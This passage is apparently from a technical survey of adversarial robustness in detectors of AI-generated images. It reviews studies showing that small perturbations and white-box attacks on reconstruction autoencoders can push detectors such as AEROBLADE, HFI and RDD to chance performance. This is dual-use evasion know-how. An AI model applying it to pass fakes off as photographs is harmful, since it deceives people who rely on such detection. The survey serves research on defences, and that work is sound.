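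Adversarial training also goes badly for detectors that don't reconstruct anything. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, tried it on several classifiers of real and generated images. PGD training cut the clean accuracy of one of them, CNNSpot, from 99.9% to 50.6%, which is no better than guessing. A gentler method left another, UnivFD, with 95.5% accuracy on clean images, but a PGD attack still reduced its accuracy to zero. Zhang and colleagues found no such collapse when they adversarially trained a network to tell dogs from cats. They report that, after adversarial training on generated images, the network's features for clean and attacked images mixed together and it gave fakes and photographs almost the same scores. A likely common cause is that generators leave faint traces, which a change of 8/255 can hide or imitate, while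 the differences between a dog and a cat are too large for such a change to erase.

A classifier can instead use robust features from a network adversarially trained on another task. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) report that this raised AUROC from 0 to 0.757 under their strongest transfer attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar detector with white-box PGD, and its accuracy on one dataset was 3.4%, so the gain may hold only against transfer attacks.

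Jiang and colleagues also tried cleaning each image with a diffusion model before detection. Even without an attack, this reduced accuracy to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. Cleaning makes a photograph more like an image the generator could have produced, which removes the difference that these detectors measure.

### When the attacker already has the detector

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, argue that keeping the detector secret would not help. (Ricker and Fischer also helped to design AEROBLADE.) Their argument goes like this:

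1. The detector works best with the autoencoder of the generator that made the fake.
2. The attacker used that generator, so the attacker has its autoencoder.
3. The autoencoder does the work that a classifier would otherwise do, so the attacker has white-box access to the detector.
4. If the defender doesn't have that autoencoder, the fake may pass without any changes. If another autoencoder happens to reconstruct it well, an attack on the first may transfer.

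They tested two attacks on AEROBLADE and two newer detectors, HFI and RDD. The first moves the image's code as far as possible, much like ARAE's training attack. The second directly raises the LPIPS distance between the perturbed image and its reconstruction. Both ran for 20 steps and changed only the fakes. Detection generally became unreliable, with an AUROC of 0.5 or less, at budgets of 3/255 or 4/255. The second attack was more effective but altered the images more visibly, as measured by LPIPS. Attacks computed on one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used others, and compressing or blurring the images afterwards did not restore reliable detection.

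The second step of the argument holds for generators that anyone can download, but not for Midjourney, which gives users images without releasing its autoencoder. Demchenko and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may be less effective for such generators. In their Midjourney tests, though, the attacker used Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder, which is also the best one for detecting Midjourney images. Anyone can download it, so the attacker and the defender can both use it in place of Midjourney's.

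A company that kept an unusual autoencoder private and checked images itself would be harder to fool, because attackers would have to rely on attacks that transfer from other autoencoders. Ricker and colleagues suggested that companies publish their autoencoders so that others could detect their images, but this would also give attackers the gradients they need.

An attacker with white-box access to the autoencoder may still lack access to part of the score. The full version of RDD also measures how well the generator's diffusion network can restore the image's code after noise is added to it. On clean Midjourney images this second measure performed close to chance, but it improved as the attacks grew stronger, because the perturbed images no longer looked like the network's own. This offset part of the damage, mainly the damage from the attack on the code. If the generator is open, the attacker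 also has its diffusion network and could attack both measures together, which Demchenko and colleagues didn't test.

Replacing LPIPS with mean squared error as the distance measure made the attack considerably weaker, and no longer effective against HFI and RDD when those detectors used only Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder. The attacker therefore benefits from knowing how the detector measures error, as well as which autoencoder it uses.

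Demchenko and colleagues tested only 300 fakes and 100 photographs. They set no thresholds, so we don't know how many fakes an operator would still catch at a false positive rate of 5%. They also didn't test any defences, and they describe doing so as the most pressing remaining work.

### What carries over to anomaly detectors

In anomaly detection, raising the error of an input that the autoencoder reconstructs well is a false-alarm attack. The successful attacks on fakes are therefore evidence that false-alarm attacks are easy, which agrees with the one-sided tests by Lo and colleagues, but not that an intruder can easily hide an anomaly. The closest equivalent to hiding an anomaly is Jiang and colleagues' attack on photographs, which worked with full access to AEROBLADE but apparently didn't transfer.

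Jiang and colleagues point out that the error is easier to raise than to lower partly because it can't fall below zero but has no fixed upper limit. They found much larger values of ρ for AEROBLADE on fakes than on photographs. Some of that gap arises because ρ measures the change relative to the starting error. Raising an error from 0.02 to 0.08 gives a ρ of 3, while lowering it from 0.08 to 0.02 gives 0.75, although the error changes by 0.06 in both cases.

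Existing tests may understate how far an attacker can raise the error. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, found that standard attacks on autoencoders often find only weak perturbations because the gradient fades as it passes through some layers. Their attack restores the gradient and damages the reconstruction significantly more under the same limit on perturbation size.

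The failure of DIRE's training doesn't apply directly to a plant's detector, because the plant's developer can retrain the autoencoder itself so that an attack distorts the reconstruction less. Jiang and colleagues retrained only the classifier, which takes the residual as input after the diffusion model has reconstructed the image. Unlike the plant's developer, they could generate as many labelled fakes as they needed. Their poor result suggests that labelled examples of both classes aren't enough when the training attacks are weak.

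*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes training an image generator's autoencoder on PGD attacks that raise its loss, but the aim is to improve the autoencoder, not to detect fakes. A detector would need a different training target from ARAE's, which is the clean input. That target helps to expose disguised anomalies, but it would help to hide fakes. If the attacker moves the fake at (3, 0) to (3, 0.6) and the network restores it perfectly to (3, 0), the error is 0.6 and the fake passes. Training the network to reproduce the altered fake would keep the error low, but the network might then reproduce photographs just as well, and the detector would flag them too.
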